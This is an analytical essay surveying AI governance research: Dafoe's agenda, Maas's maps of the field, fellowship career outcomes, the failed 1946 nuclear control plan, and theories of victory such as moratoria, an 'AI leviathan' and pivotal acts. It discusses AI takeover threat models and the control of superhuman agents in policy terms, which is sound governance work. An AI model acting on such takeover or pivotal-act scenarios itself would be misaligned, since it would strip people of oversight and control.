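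Dafoe also listed conditions under which states are more likely to cooperate. Several were unfavourable in the case of AI. States had no simple, agreed idea of what compliance would mean, they couldn't easily verify it, and a state that kept its promise could lose a lot if another cheated. But they might come to see a shared interest in avoiding disaster, and in 2018 he thought that relations between China and the West were more cooperative than those between rivals in other arms races. That judgement was harder to defend after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022.

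For states that do want an agreement, Dafoe suggested four kinds of institution, each stronger than the last. The first would only publish safety standards, which he thought almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible. The second would also inspect states and rule on violations, but leave other states to impose sanctions. The third would enforce the rules itself. The fourth would control the dangerous technology, as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. It would need very careful design because nobody could easily resist it.

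### Ideal governance and the policy layer

The third cluster is about what people would build if they could cooperate. Dafoe considered it the least developed part of both his agenda and the field. It begins with questions about values, where he saw a tension between security and autonomy. Preventing anyone from building dangerous AI might require extensive surveillance or central control of development, but a totalitarian government would want the same powers. Research on institutions therefore has to look for the least intrusive arrangement that works, and for protections such as elections, independent courts and divided powers that would stop anyone from seizing control of that arrangement.

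Dafoe also wanted researchers to offer simple, positive visions of the future. If safe AI would make everyone vastly better off, it is foolish for countries to increase the danger by fighting over their shares. He saw an advantage in settling some of this early, because companies and countries may agree to share the gains while nobody knows who will become rich from AI. The eventual winner would have less reason to agree.

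Earlier that year, in the abstract of the Stanford talk *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe (2018) had described the third cluster as a choice among options "given our understanding" of the other two. This sounds much like doing research first and governance afterwards. The August version calls the clusters complementary, but the technical landscape is still a foundation for the others. So the view that strategy is part of governance is compatible with doing some of the strategic work first.

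Dafoe's 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, add a fourth layer called "policy" but no layer for strategy, despite the title. The policy layer turns long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. The example is the Windfall Clause, with a possible threshold of a trillion dollars in annual profits.

One of the slides also shows why forecasts alone aren't enough to choose a policy. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction. He believed the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Leo Szilard believed it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. They disagreed about how to respond to a 10% chance, so a more precise forecast might not have resolved their disagreement.

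### Maas's map of problems, options and proposals

By November 2023, five years after the agenda, enough research had accumulated for Maas to catalogue it in a review, *Advanced AI governance*. The review defines the field as the "study and shaping" of governance systems, so it covers both research and practice. It divides the work into three parts: problem-clarifying work on what the challenge is, option-identifying work on who could do what about it, and prescriptive work on which priorities and policies to recommend.

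Most of the first part is about strategic parameters, such as the cost of safety, which can determine which measures make sense. Dafoe had described optimists who expected preventing catastrophe to cost 1–10% as much as developing the system, and pessimists who expected it to cost more than the system itself. Suppose a system costs $1 billion and adequate safety work adds $50 million. A $200 million fine with a 50% chance of catching offenders would make it unprofitable to skip the work, because the expected fine is $100 million. If safety costs $2 billion, the same fine is too small, and governments might have to control development directly. A lawyer drafting the fine therefore needs an estimate of the cost of safety, which only technical research can provide.

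Maas sorted such parameters into three groups. Technical parameters include timelines, threat models and the difficulty of alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend). Deployment parameters concern who will be able to build advanced AI and how careful they are likely to be. Governance parameters include public trust, the laws that already apply to AI, and governments' capacity to enforce new ones.

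He added many lessons from theory and history. For instance, 69 states with civilian nuclear programmes have at some time seemed able to pursue nuclear weapons. Ten of them acquired such weapons, and seven more started a weapons programme but abandoned it. States therefore do not always build the most powerful weapons they can, although reactors may be easier for inspectors to monitor than software.

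Legal details can also affect whether a safety technology is shared. The United States leaked to the Soviet Union a design for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the late 2000s it wanted to help Pakistan secure its arsenal, but American law forbade exporting these locks to states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Pakistan. Anyone who hopes that a leading AI company or country will share its safety methods should check for similar legal obstacles.

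The second part of the review identifies actors, the levers they can use, and the pathways by which other people can influence them. For a training ceiling, the actor might be a legislature and the lever a licence for large training runs. One pathway would be for a researcher to give legislators usable technical information. Courts are also actors, and people can influence their decisions through legal scholarship or training courses for judges.

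Levers can also change strategic parameters. Export controls on chips, for example, may alter which country leads in AI. This makes it hard to settle strategy before governance starts, because the facts strategists study depend partly on what governments do in the meantime.

The third part covers proposals such as licensing, a pause in AI development and new international institutions, along with general advice on designing regulation and accounts of how research might lead to good outcomes. Maas noted that there was more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals. This fits the field's history, as researchers spent years on foundational questions before many governments wanted to regulate AI.

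He estimated that the review captured "at best ~70%" of the work on many of its topics, and probably less. Unpublished work is especially underrepresented because he mostly left out unpublished drafts, though he thought that a significant share of the field's key work was unpublished. If a heading in the review has no sources beneath it, nobody may have studied the topic, or people may have studied it privately.

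### The same questions on three maps

The table places three questions according to the definitions that Dafoe, Maas and Clarke gave.

| Question | Dafoe | *Advanced AI governance* | Clarke |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will transformative AI arrive? | Technical landscape: forecasting progress | Problem-clarifying: technical parameters | Strategy research |
| Who will build it first? | Technical landscape for the distribution of inputs; AI politics for the race | Problem-clarifying: deployment parameters | Strategy research |
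| How can states verify an agreement? | AI politics: international security, with technical questions under AI safety | All three parts: lessons from arms control, inspection as a lever, and proposed agreements | Mostly tactics research |

Dafoe's scheme is most useful for seeing what expertise a question needs. Verification, for example, falls under both safety and international security because engineers have to find something inspectors can check and diplomats have to persuade states to admit the inspectors. But the three clusters don't show who should act on the answer to a question, a gap that the 2019 policy layer partly fills.

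Maas's scheme is better for that purpose because it connects actors with their levers, but it presents important and trivial entries in the same way. For example, the list of chip companies gives Intel 62% of the market for graphics processors and Nvidia 20%. These shares make sense only if they include the graphics chips in ordinary personal computers. Nvidia was far more important for training large AI models. Maas warned that the importance of each actor "differs hugely between worldviews", so readers have to apply their own worldview to use the list.

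Clarke's spectrum shows how far a piece of work is from changing a policy more clearly than it shows what the work involves. The first two questions in the table are both strategy research, although one might need a statistician and the other an expert on Chinese industry. Their practical consequences also differ. In *AI governance and strategy*, a list of research questions, Barnard and Robertson ask whether a Chinese laboratory could build transformative AI before an American one, what safety measures it would adopt, and how quickly it could catch up if it came second. If a Chinese laboratory is likely to be close behind and less careful, slowing down American developers looks less attractive.

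These arrangements cannot prove that strategy is part of governance, since authors draw the boundary to suit their purposes. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey by researchers concerned with problems such as algorithmic bias and misinformation, organises AI governance around intrinsic, derivative and ethical security. It also includes technical methods that Dafoe would probably have classed as safety. A more practical test of his boundary is whether people do better work when they treat all these questions as one field.

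### The case for a broad field

In a 2022 chapter, the first in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues), Dafoe argued that the field should be ambitious in scope and welcome people with different motives. Part of the field would still give priority to existential risk, but researchers working on different risks often need the same knowledge and can support the same policies.

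His main recommendation was "scalable governance", work on today's problems that will also help with extreme ones later. He compared it to a change in AI safety, where researchers began with thought experiments about superintelligence and later added experiments on existing systems. The experiments let them test whether a method worked before anyone's survival depended on it.

The study of institutions offers a similar opportunity. Societies have long struggled to control corporations, armies and political parties, and their solutions sometimes fail, as when a company deceives its investors or generals stage a coup. Dafoe saw controlling advanced AI as a related problem, in which the agent may be far more intelligent than its supervisors. If he is right, specialists in corporate oversight or civilian control of the military have knowledge that AI researchers need, though few of these specialists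 would call their work AI strategy.

The chapter also gives a method for moving from a technical question to an institutional one. Researchers identify who bears the harm, then ask whether an existing body has the authority, knowledge and influence to prevent it. Traffic safety agencies are an obvious choice for self-driving cars, though they would need new tests and a plan for hackers who attack a whole fleet at once. Governing a military AI race is much harder because no existing institution has anywhere near enough power over the states involved.

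Breadth has drawbacks, some of which Dafoe acknowledged in 2018. He preferred a fairly wide definition of transformative AI partly because it let the field learn from a larger conversation, but he admitted that it might divert attention from the most important impacts. His first category of risk widened from robust totalitarianism in the agenda to "inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism" in the chapter. Research on inequality and turbulence could reveal little about a regime that nobody can overthrow.

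How far the lessons scale is also uncertain. Regulators of self-driving cars can study thousands of crashes and revise their rules, but nobody can do that with a disaster that happens once. Scalable governance is therefore most convincing for skills such as auditing a company or inspecting a data centre, which people can practise many times on systems that aren't yet very dangerous. It is less convincing for deciding whether to build superintelligence at all.

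### Choosing what to work on

A long list of questions also leaves the reader without an order of priority. Dafoe warned readers not to expect strong advice about what to work on. This was deliberate, because although he was willing to make recommendations to individuals, he thought the community had a vast range of work to do and that people should specialise according to their comparative advantage, interests and insight.

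Comparative advantage is a better reply than it may first appear. Suppose Ann can write four good papers a year on forecasting or two on verification, while Ben can write one on either. Ann is better at both, but she gives up two forecasting papers for each verification paper she writes, while Ben gives up only one. If Ann spends half the year on each subject and Ben works on forecasting, they produce three forecasting papers and one on verification. If Ann does only forecasting and Ben only verification, they produce four forecasting papers and one on verification. That is one more paper, and they don't have to agree on which subject matters more.

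The reply fails when one question matters much more than the others. If a verification paper is worth ten times as much as a forecasting paper, specialising produces four forecasting papers and one verification paper, worth 14 units in total. If both researchers write about verification, they produce three papers worth 30 units. Ann and Ben can't decide how to divide their time without some idea of these values, and a funder choosing among a hundred researchers has the same problem. Dafoe told researchers to favour questions that are important, tractable and neglected, but judging importance already requires a view about strategy.

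His simplest advice was to begin with whatever "most grab[s] you" and start working furiously. That is sensible for a new researcher, who will probably do better work on a question that holds their attention. But if a whole field followed it, dull but necessary subjects could go unstudied. Dafoe himself describes ideal governance as the least developed cluster, which suggests that an area can stay small even when its importance is widely acknowledged.

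Barnard and Robertson took the opposite approach and put governance and strategy into one list. They chose its items mainly by what Barnard thought most useful at the margin. He doubted that international agreements on AI would matter much, and wasn't convinced that people worried about existential risk should focus on misuse. These choices make the list easier to act on, but they are one person's judgements. Neither Barnard nor Robertson had held a position in AI governance research or implementation. Anyone who shares Dafoe's concern about an international race would choose differently.

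Maas treated prioritisation as a separate research task and put it in the third part of his map, after the study of actors and levers. Clarke put the choice of high-level goals first. Maas's order makes sense if the best goal depends on what people can achieve, for instance on whether states would allow inspections. But researchers need at least a provisional goal to know which of several hundred actors and levers to study, so in practice they have to alternate between setting goals and studying actors and levers.

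Maas collected several accounts of how research could improve the outcome. Garfinkel describes three routes: becoming a decision-maker or getting close enough to influence one, spreading good ideas that decision-makers might pick up, and producing and testing the ideas. Dafoe puts more weight on building assets, such as expertise, for decisions that nobody can yet foresee.

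## The view that governance should mainly prepare people to decide well

In a 2020 essay written at the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe described a model in which research produces assets that later help someone make an important decision well. That person might be a general, a diplomat, a chief executive or an AI researcher, and may not yet know that the decision is coming. Assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared sense of the risks and competent advisers whom powerful people trust.

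Someone who accepts this view can start work on the training ceiling before anyone knows whether the ceiling is a good idea. A researcher might spend two years on how inspectors could check a data centre, and then changes in hardware might make the report useless. The researcher would still understand data centres, know the officials responsible for them, and be able to help a government that has to decide something quickly.

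### What research is worth if nobody uses the answer

This essay is the source of Clarke's contrast between the product model, in which research is valuable for its answers, and the field-building model, in which it is valuable mainly for what the researchers gain. Dafoe's example of the product model is work on a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knew in advance what a good result would be. He thought researchers help keep this model popular because they have to tell funders a concrete story about what a grant will achieve. In the field-building model, research also benefits the field as a whole, which becomes better at finding and training newcomers.

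Dafoe guessed that the answers themselves account for only about a fifth of the value of AI governance research, and the other assets for the rest. He gave no data or calculation, so this is an experienced person's judgement. For AI safety, he thought the other assets made up a smaller share, though still more than half.

Taken literally, the estimate means that a project worth 100 units on average would still be worth 80 if nobody used its conclusions. But those 80 units also depend on the quality of the research, because a researcher who writes a careless report learns less and loses credibility. Dafoe therefore thought that most people should probably concentrate on producing good research. He compared this to government funding of basic science, where committees choose projects on merit even though much of the public benefit comes from the people and businesses that develop around the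 research.

He expected the product model to fit better as a problem becomes urgent and clearly defined and somebody has to write down an answer. That has happened to parts of AI governance since 2020. In its plans for 2026, GovAI expected much of its risk management work to address how companies can comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the European Union. A company facing such a law needs the answer itself, so 80% is probably too high for that kind of work.

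### Three perspectives on advanced AI

The range of expertise the field needs depends partly on what people expect advanced AI to look like. In what Dafoe called the superintelligence perspective, the main concern is an AI agent far more capable than humans. He thought this perspective was most illuminating if takeoff is fast. People would have to make the agent safe and manage the race to build it. They would also have to decide how its developer should control it and share its benefits, a problem he called "constitution design".

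The AI ecology perspective considers a large and varied population of AI systems instead of a single agent, with some systems more like services or companies. Drexler expected many narrow services, each superhuman at its own task. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a world in which machine agents have displaced humans economically without a superintelligence ever taking over.

Many economists and policy analysts think of AI as a general purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. From this perspective, even fairly ordinary AI systems could make surveillance cheap, reduce workers' share of income or shift military power between countries.

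The perspectives also affect where people look for the cause of a disaster. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when the user intends harm. An accident is an unintended harm that the developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. In both cases, someone could have averted the harm shortly before it happened. Structural risks come from the circumstances in which many people make their choices. For example, the combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, but it is hard to name anyone whose malice or carelessness caused them.

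Someone who expects superintelligence soon should concentrate on helping the few groups most likely to build it improve their safety expertise and decision-making. Someone who expects AI to be more like electricity has to influence many more people. For instance, better undersea sensors and faster analysis of satellite images could make a country fear that a rival can destroy its nuclear weapons in a first strike. A laboratory's safety team can do little about that, so governance work would need to reach defence officials and arms control negotiators. If the worry is monopoly, it would need to reach competition authorities. Dafoe argued that indirect causes of catastrophe can deserve as much attention as direct ones, just as reducing smoking can do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy.

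One reader objected that competition doesn't always make products less safe, since people willingly pay more for safe cars, but thought AI was different because an unsafe system could harm third parties. Dafoe agreed that this makes a race much worse, but replied that rivals may take excessive risks even if only they would suffer. The pressure to do so depends on how much extra investment raises the chance of winning, which can be a lot when the competitors are level. If harm to third parties is the whole problem, a legislature could make developers pay for it, but if competition itself also drives excessive risk-taking, the rivals may need an agreement with one another.

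Dafoe was unsure which perspective would prove most important, so he wanted the field to invest in all three. Another reader doubted that they belonged in one field, because advising a Manhattan Project for superintelligence seemed to have little in common with protecting equality from ordinary automation. Someone replied that the expertise overlaps, for example in the history of earlier technologies, and that people could specialise once they knew which problems were most pressing. The reader who had raised the doubt still didn't see what studying nuclear weapons would reveal about inequality, which is a fair point. Investing in all three perspectives protects the field if it is wrong about the future, but it also means that many experts will have prepared for problems that never become important.

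### The attempt to control the atomic bomb

Dafoe predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years ahead would be "almost guaranteed to fail". He drew an analogy with the 1945–46 attempt to control nuclear weapons.

H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped Szilard see early that avoiding an arms race would require global control. People could foresee the general problem, but not the details. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a United Nations authority that would control the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous step in using it. Countries could still run their own nuclear power stations. Most people working on the plan knew little about atomic energy, so the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had to teach them before he led the drafting.

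President Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States in the negotiations, and Baruch rewrote the plan. His version removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. It began with a survey of Soviet resources and had the United States give up its bombs only at the end. The Soviet Union proposed that every country destroy its bombs within three months, but only the United States had any at the time. In December, ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

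Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode in more detail and found good reasons to distrust early plans. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied heavily on "denaturing", or adding another isotope to reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb, which was speculative and didn't work out. The planners also thought that uranium ore was rare enough to control, but by the 1950s it had proved more abundant (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Officials struggled even with facts that their own government had. An American war plan from January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven.

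Dafoe concluded that the world needs experts on many subjects who can adapt their knowledge to the situation and have trusted access to decision-makers. The history supports his point about access. The atomic scientists had prestige and powerful organisations, but they weren't in Truman's inner circle, and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared. Oppenheimer made a poor impression on Truman at their first private meeting, which is one reason he had little influence on policy in 1946 beyond the report.

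However, Zaidi and Dafoe also concluded that better-informed policymaking probably wouldn't have secured international control. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet facilities to attack, and Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. The case is therefore decent evidence that detailed plans go wrong, but weak evidence that preparing people would have led to a better result. It is also only one case, and it differs from AI in important ways, including that governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies develop most AI.

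The failed plan also remained influential for longer than Dafoe's lesson suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is a weaker version of the authority the Americans had proposed, and Summerscales writes that later non-proliferation schemes kept the plan's emphasis on controlling materials rather than information. A written proposal can be useful long after the negotiations it was written for, which is a success under the product model.

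### Building credibility for a crunch time

In 2021 Muehlhauser gave individuals advice based on similar reasoning. He thought the field was short of longtermists, clear goals, and research projects that outsiders could take on. One promising response, in his view, was for people to spend many years in increasingly responsible jobs, earning credibility and continuing to study the problem. They would then be able to act once it became clearer what to do.

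Muehlhauser guessed that if a crunch time came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. He expected many of the key decisions to come from technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other countries, from companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps from a few important chip companies. He didn't argue for these guesses, and he warned that many of the most important decisions might come before the crunch time.

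The advice works much better for the later dates. A graduate who joined a ministry in 2021 could be running a department by 2050. If the crunch time has already begun and lasts only two years, the same graduate will spend it as a fairly junior official. In that case it is quicker to teach AI to people who already have experience and standing, as some programmes do. Calvin Duff, one of IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, spent a decade in the British Foreign Office before taking a fellowship at GovAI, where he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI.

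### Where the trained people went

Fellowships are the most direct attempt to produce the people Dafoe had in mind. GovAI's fellowships last three months and combine a supervised research project with seminars and introductions to people in the field. It received 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted either 74 or 81 fellows (its annual report gives both numbers). About 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or different fields, including AI safety.

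The programme has kept growing. GovAI held its first Washington fellowship in autumn 2025 and another the following summer, described in its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). It has also added a new "Applied Track", which gives fellows projects other than research. Some of these are submitted by funders or by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

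Christopher Clay looked at 647 alumni of nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety. He didn't formally define such work and was "eyeballing it a bit". His sample also included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field may be less likely to do so. More than a fifth had done at least one other fellowship. ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, for example, describes a woman who went from ERA's fellowship to a post at GovAI and then to AI governance work at Microsoft.

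The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows directly in American government offices and think tanks. According to its notice in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. This figure comes from a recruitment notice and covers technology policy generally, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

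These numbers are good evidence that alumni reach the institutions that make decisions about AI, but much weaker evidence that the fellowships got them there. GovAI accepts fewer than one applicant in 200, and people who can win a place would often have found good jobs without it. Clay hasn't measured the fellowships' effect on careers and has asked for help measuring it. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

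It is harder still to show that any of these people changed a decision. The best candidate is probably Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code sets out how companies can meet their legal obligations for the models that pose the greatest risks. Anderljung had a chance to influence it, but nobody has shown which provisions would be different if someone else had held the post. By November 2025, Jade Leung, who had commented on Flynn's draft in 2017, had become the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Muehlhauser recommended this kind of career, but her senior position only gives her an opportunity to make better decisions.

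Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow before he introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported the connection, but Banks's office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The article's clearest claim of influence concerns research. Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". Matheny had a reason to claim influence, and "informed" could mean very little. But if he was right, the answers in those analyses mattered, as did his access to the people who used them.

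### Pulling in different directions

Training people without an agreed aim may produce experts whose efforts cancel out. Suppose ten former fellows advise a government on a ceiling on AI training, and each can change the chance of its adoption by one percentage point. If five favour the ceiling and five oppose it, their combined effect is zero, even if better preparation doubles everyone's influence.

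The atomic scientists had a similar problem when senior figures, including Oppenheimer, supported a domestic atomic energy bill that the military also backed and most ordinary atomic scientists opposed. Zaidi and Dafoe think the dispute may have made it harder for the scientists to work together on international control. Horizon's fellows also disagree about export controls, and some have written against burdensome AI regulation. Clay estimated that about 30 people in his dataset worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, where they may be speeding up the technology that other alumni want to slow down.

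A supporter of Dafoe's view can reply that agreeing on an aim too early would be worse if the aim turned out to be wrong. Decisions also go badly because people misunderstand the facts. Baruch spent much of the 1946 negotiations insisting on an end to the veto. Critics pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war. An adviser who made this clear would have helped anyone who sincerely wanted an agreement, whatever they thought of the Soviet Union. Similarly, a minister who wants a training ceiling and one who doesn't both need to know whether inspectors could detect a secret training run.

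The reply is convincing when people disagree about facts, but less so when they want different things. If one adviser wants to slow AI down everywhere and another wants the United States to stay ahead of China, knowing more about inspections may not help them agree. The case for training people without an agreed aim is therefore stronger for skills such as verification than for general political influence.

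Giving the programmes a firmer aim would also have a drawback. Horizon received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies that matter to their funders. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and leaves the fellows' work to their host offices. That neutrality makes it easier for both parties to accept fellows, and at the time Horizon had placed nine with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. It also means a funder can't know which policies those fellows will support when important decisions come.

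## Dividing the field by the outcome people aim for

Two former fellows might both study how inspectors could detect a secret training run, although one hopes for a worldwide halt to AI development and the other wants the United States to build superintelligence before China does. Clarke's spectrum puts them side by side because it sorts people by their type of work. Maps that sort people by their plan put the two fellows far apart, which makes it easier to see that they will disagree about what to do if the inspectors find something.

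### Theories of victory

A theory of victory is a complete account of how humanity could get safely through the arrival of advanced AI. Stein-Perlman (2023), writing for AI Impacts, described this as one of ten ways to approach strategy. A researcher imagines a future that goes well, works out what made it possible, and looks for ways to bring those conditions about. Threat models help because knowing how a disaster would happen helps a researcher work out what a solution has to do.

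In February 2024, Convergence, the group that made the 2019 case for strategy research, published *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, which proposes testing strategies against both threat models and theories of victory. Convergence then argued that AI governance needs a positive goal, which it called "existential security". This is a state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is close to zero, permanently or at least for as long as people need to plan the future carefully.

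The main argument is that even a small risk adds up if it never ends. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of surviving n years is 0.99^n, which is 37% for a century and less than 1% for five centuries. Convergence therefore thought that keeping the risk tolerable wasn't enough. It also argued, on practical grounds, that people in governance may find it easier to work towards one outcome than to avoid a dozen, just as new chess players often find it easier to learn one good arrangement of their pieces than to memorise every trap.

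The arithmetic assumes that the risk stays constant. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds 2%, so steady improvement could also make humanity secure without anyone designing the end state beforehand. The practical argument is stronger, because people who each deal with a separate threat can easily undermine one another.

Convergence defines a theory of victory as an end state and a strategy for reaching it. The end state has to be safe for centuries and leave humanity free to change course. The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily. It also has to tell people what to do, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. The strategy should work in many circumstances, so it will probably be a set of instructions for different cases.

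Convergence discussed three candidate outcomes without choosing between them. Under a moratorium, countries agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold and keep it stopped. An "AI leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that is powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building dangerous AI. Shortly after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell suggested something similar for nuclear weapons, that the United States could use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament on other countries. The third candidate is defensive acceleration, an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments and companies would speed up technologies that protect people, such as cybersecurity, so that defence stays ahead of attack.

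One of the comparisons Convergence made between these candidates is flawed. Convergence suggested that a leviathan isn't worth building if the first such system is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed. The relevant comparison is between the two chances of success. Suppose the leviathan has a 30% chance of having bad goals and the moratorium has a 20% chance of succeeding. The leviathan then has a 70% chance of having good goals, so it is still the better bet if the two failures are equally bad.

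Readers mainly objected to the whole approach. One pointed out that military planners develop theories of victory by studying what failed in earlier wars, whereas nobody has lived through the arrival of transformative AI. The same reader doubted that any country could keep a monopoly on it, since Soviet spies had helped to end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Convergence replied that the Soviet Union still needed several years to build a weapon, and that a country with transformative AI might use it to stop spies. This partly answers the point about espionage, but the lack of precedents is a more serious problem and a good reason to treat any of these plans as tentative. Stating a plan is still useful, because people who refuse to do so usually have one they haven't examined.

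Another reader argued that a permanent moratorium would eventually have to cover home computers. A machine that performs 10^14 operations a second would need more than 30,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. But if better algorithms halve the computing required every year, then after 20 years the same machine could train an equally capable model in about 11 days. The reader thought that controlling data centres alone might be enough for 10 or 20 years, so a training ceiling looks much more practical as a way to buy time than as an end state.

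### Fifteen perspectives

*Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas, 2022) had earlier divided the field in much more detail, into fifteen "strategic perspectives". Each is a cluster of views that share assumptions about AI and politics, a rough theory of victory, historical analogies and a list of things to do. Maas planned to examine each perspective separately, but the series stalled after two posts. The published descriptions are therefore mostly slogans, and some of the assumptions below are inferences from them.

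The exploratory perspective, like Flynn's 2017 essay, puts research before action. This assumes that research can reduce the uncertainty before the important decisions arrive.

Two perspectives rely mainly on engineering. In "pivotal engineering", developers are thought to have only one chance to get the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work) right. If they succeed, they use it for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that stops anyone else from releasing an unsafe AGI. This approach makes most sense if progress is sudden and governments can't help much. In "prosaic engineering", people develop safety tools on existing systems and persuade laboratories to use them, on the assumption that the tools will still work on much more capable systems.

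Some people would back one developer in the race and help it build AGI first. They have to believe that they can recognise a trustworthy developer and that it will remain trustworthy after it has built AGI. The "coalitional" alternative is a joint programme that would prevent a race and share the benefits. It requires rivals to trust one another with what may be the most valuable technology in the world.

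Three perspectives favour regulation, and the training ceiling could fit any of them. An "anticipatory" legislature would pass a ceiling today with transformative AI in mind, so it would need to know roughly what such AI will look like. A "path-setting" legislature would regulate today's models and hope to set a good precedent. An "adaptation-enabling" legislature would let a regulator change the ceiling easily, so that a bad early choice does less damage. The United States repeatedly changed its limit on computer exports, which is a good argument for this flexibility.

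"Network-building" means developing a talented, influential community that can advise decision-makers when the decisive choices are made, much as Dafoe and Muehlhauser recommended. "Environment-shaping" means improving institutions, norms and the general competence of society. Both assume that those choices are still to come and that the people who make them will listen.

People with the "containing" perspective want to delay AGI or prevent it permanently. They must think that building it is very dangerous and that countries can cooperate well enough to stop. The "system-changing" perspective is even more radical, because its supporters think the world must first change fundamentally for any good outcome to be possible.

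The sceptics expect transformative AI to be impossible, don't think long-term effects should take priority, or doubt that anyone can reliably influence the distant future. Others accept the concern but think different existential risks are more certain or easier to reduce. Maas left the fifteenth place in his list for an approach he hadn't thought of.

One reader identified with ten of the perspectives and concluded, "We should more or less do all of these!" The reader preferred to see them as different ways to improve the future, with people taking whichever opportunities arise. Maas agreed that many were compatible and that a mixture was probably best while so much was unknown, but said that someone who became more confident about a particular scenario would no longer find them all equally worth funding.

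Some of the plans also conflict directly. An anticipatory campaigner would talk openly to policymakers about AGI, while some network-builders would avoid the subject for fear of doing harm. If the community supports one company or country, its rivals have less reason to join a coalition it is also promoting. The plans are mostly compatible in research and training, but much less so in public advocacy, where one group's campaign can make another's impossible.

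Maas weakly preferred to combine research, prosaic engineering, path-setting, flexible regulation, networks and better institutions by default. If AGI were extremely close and alignment had reasonably good odds, he would switch to anticipatory regulation and pivotal engineering. If alignment were very unlikely to succeed, he would switch to containment. Such a rule is more useful than a fixed position because other people can ask what evidence would trigger each switch.

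The second post, Maas's *Components of strategic clarity*, distinguishes three things the field might want. Strategic clarity means having a well-grounded account of what to do and why. Consensus means that almost everyone shares the same account. Coherence only requires that different groups don't catastrophically interfere with one another. Maas thought a field without consensus might do well, or even better, if each group had a clear plan and the plans were coherent. The ten advisers who cancel each other out over a training ceiling would lack even coherence.

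People outside the field may see less variety in it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) sorts visions of AI into those of people worried about existential risk, accelerationists who want to develop AI quickly, and critical scholars concerned with existing harms. Most of Maas's perspectives would fall into the first group. The paper also warns that such visions can narrow the range of policies that governments consider. This could happen even with fifteen plans if they all start from the same view of the danger.

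### Three global strategies

Later in 2024, a follow-up to Convergence's theories of victory compared three global strategies. In "Cooperative Development", several developers continue under national and international rules, and the more responsible ones stay ahead long enough to build defences before dangerous systems spread. In "Strategic Advantage", the United States, perhaps with allies, takes control of its leading laboratories and races to build aligned AI that can protect it from everyone else. Under a "Global Moratorium", countries jointly stop development above some level of capability until they have good safeguards.

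The comparison depends mainly on how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard alignment is, rated from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. Levels 4 to 7 require techniques that are still experimental, such as examining a model's internal workings for signs of deception. At levels 8 to 10, developers need fundamentally new methods, or alignment is impossible.

Cooperative Development suits easy alignment and long timelines, because regulators and defensive technologies have time to catch up. If transformative AI is far enough away, it is the preferred strategy in the comparison, however hard alignment is. Strategic Advantage becomes more attractive when transformative AI is less than five years away and alignment is easy or moderately hard, because states have little time to reach an agreement and the greater danger may be that criminals or hostile governments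 misuse AI.

If alignment is very hard and transformative AI is fairly close, a moratorium looks better, because nobody can control the result, whoever wins the race. A moratorium also looks somewhat better if transformative AI is only two or three years away, even if alignment is easy, because society would have almost no time to prepare for misuse and upheaval.

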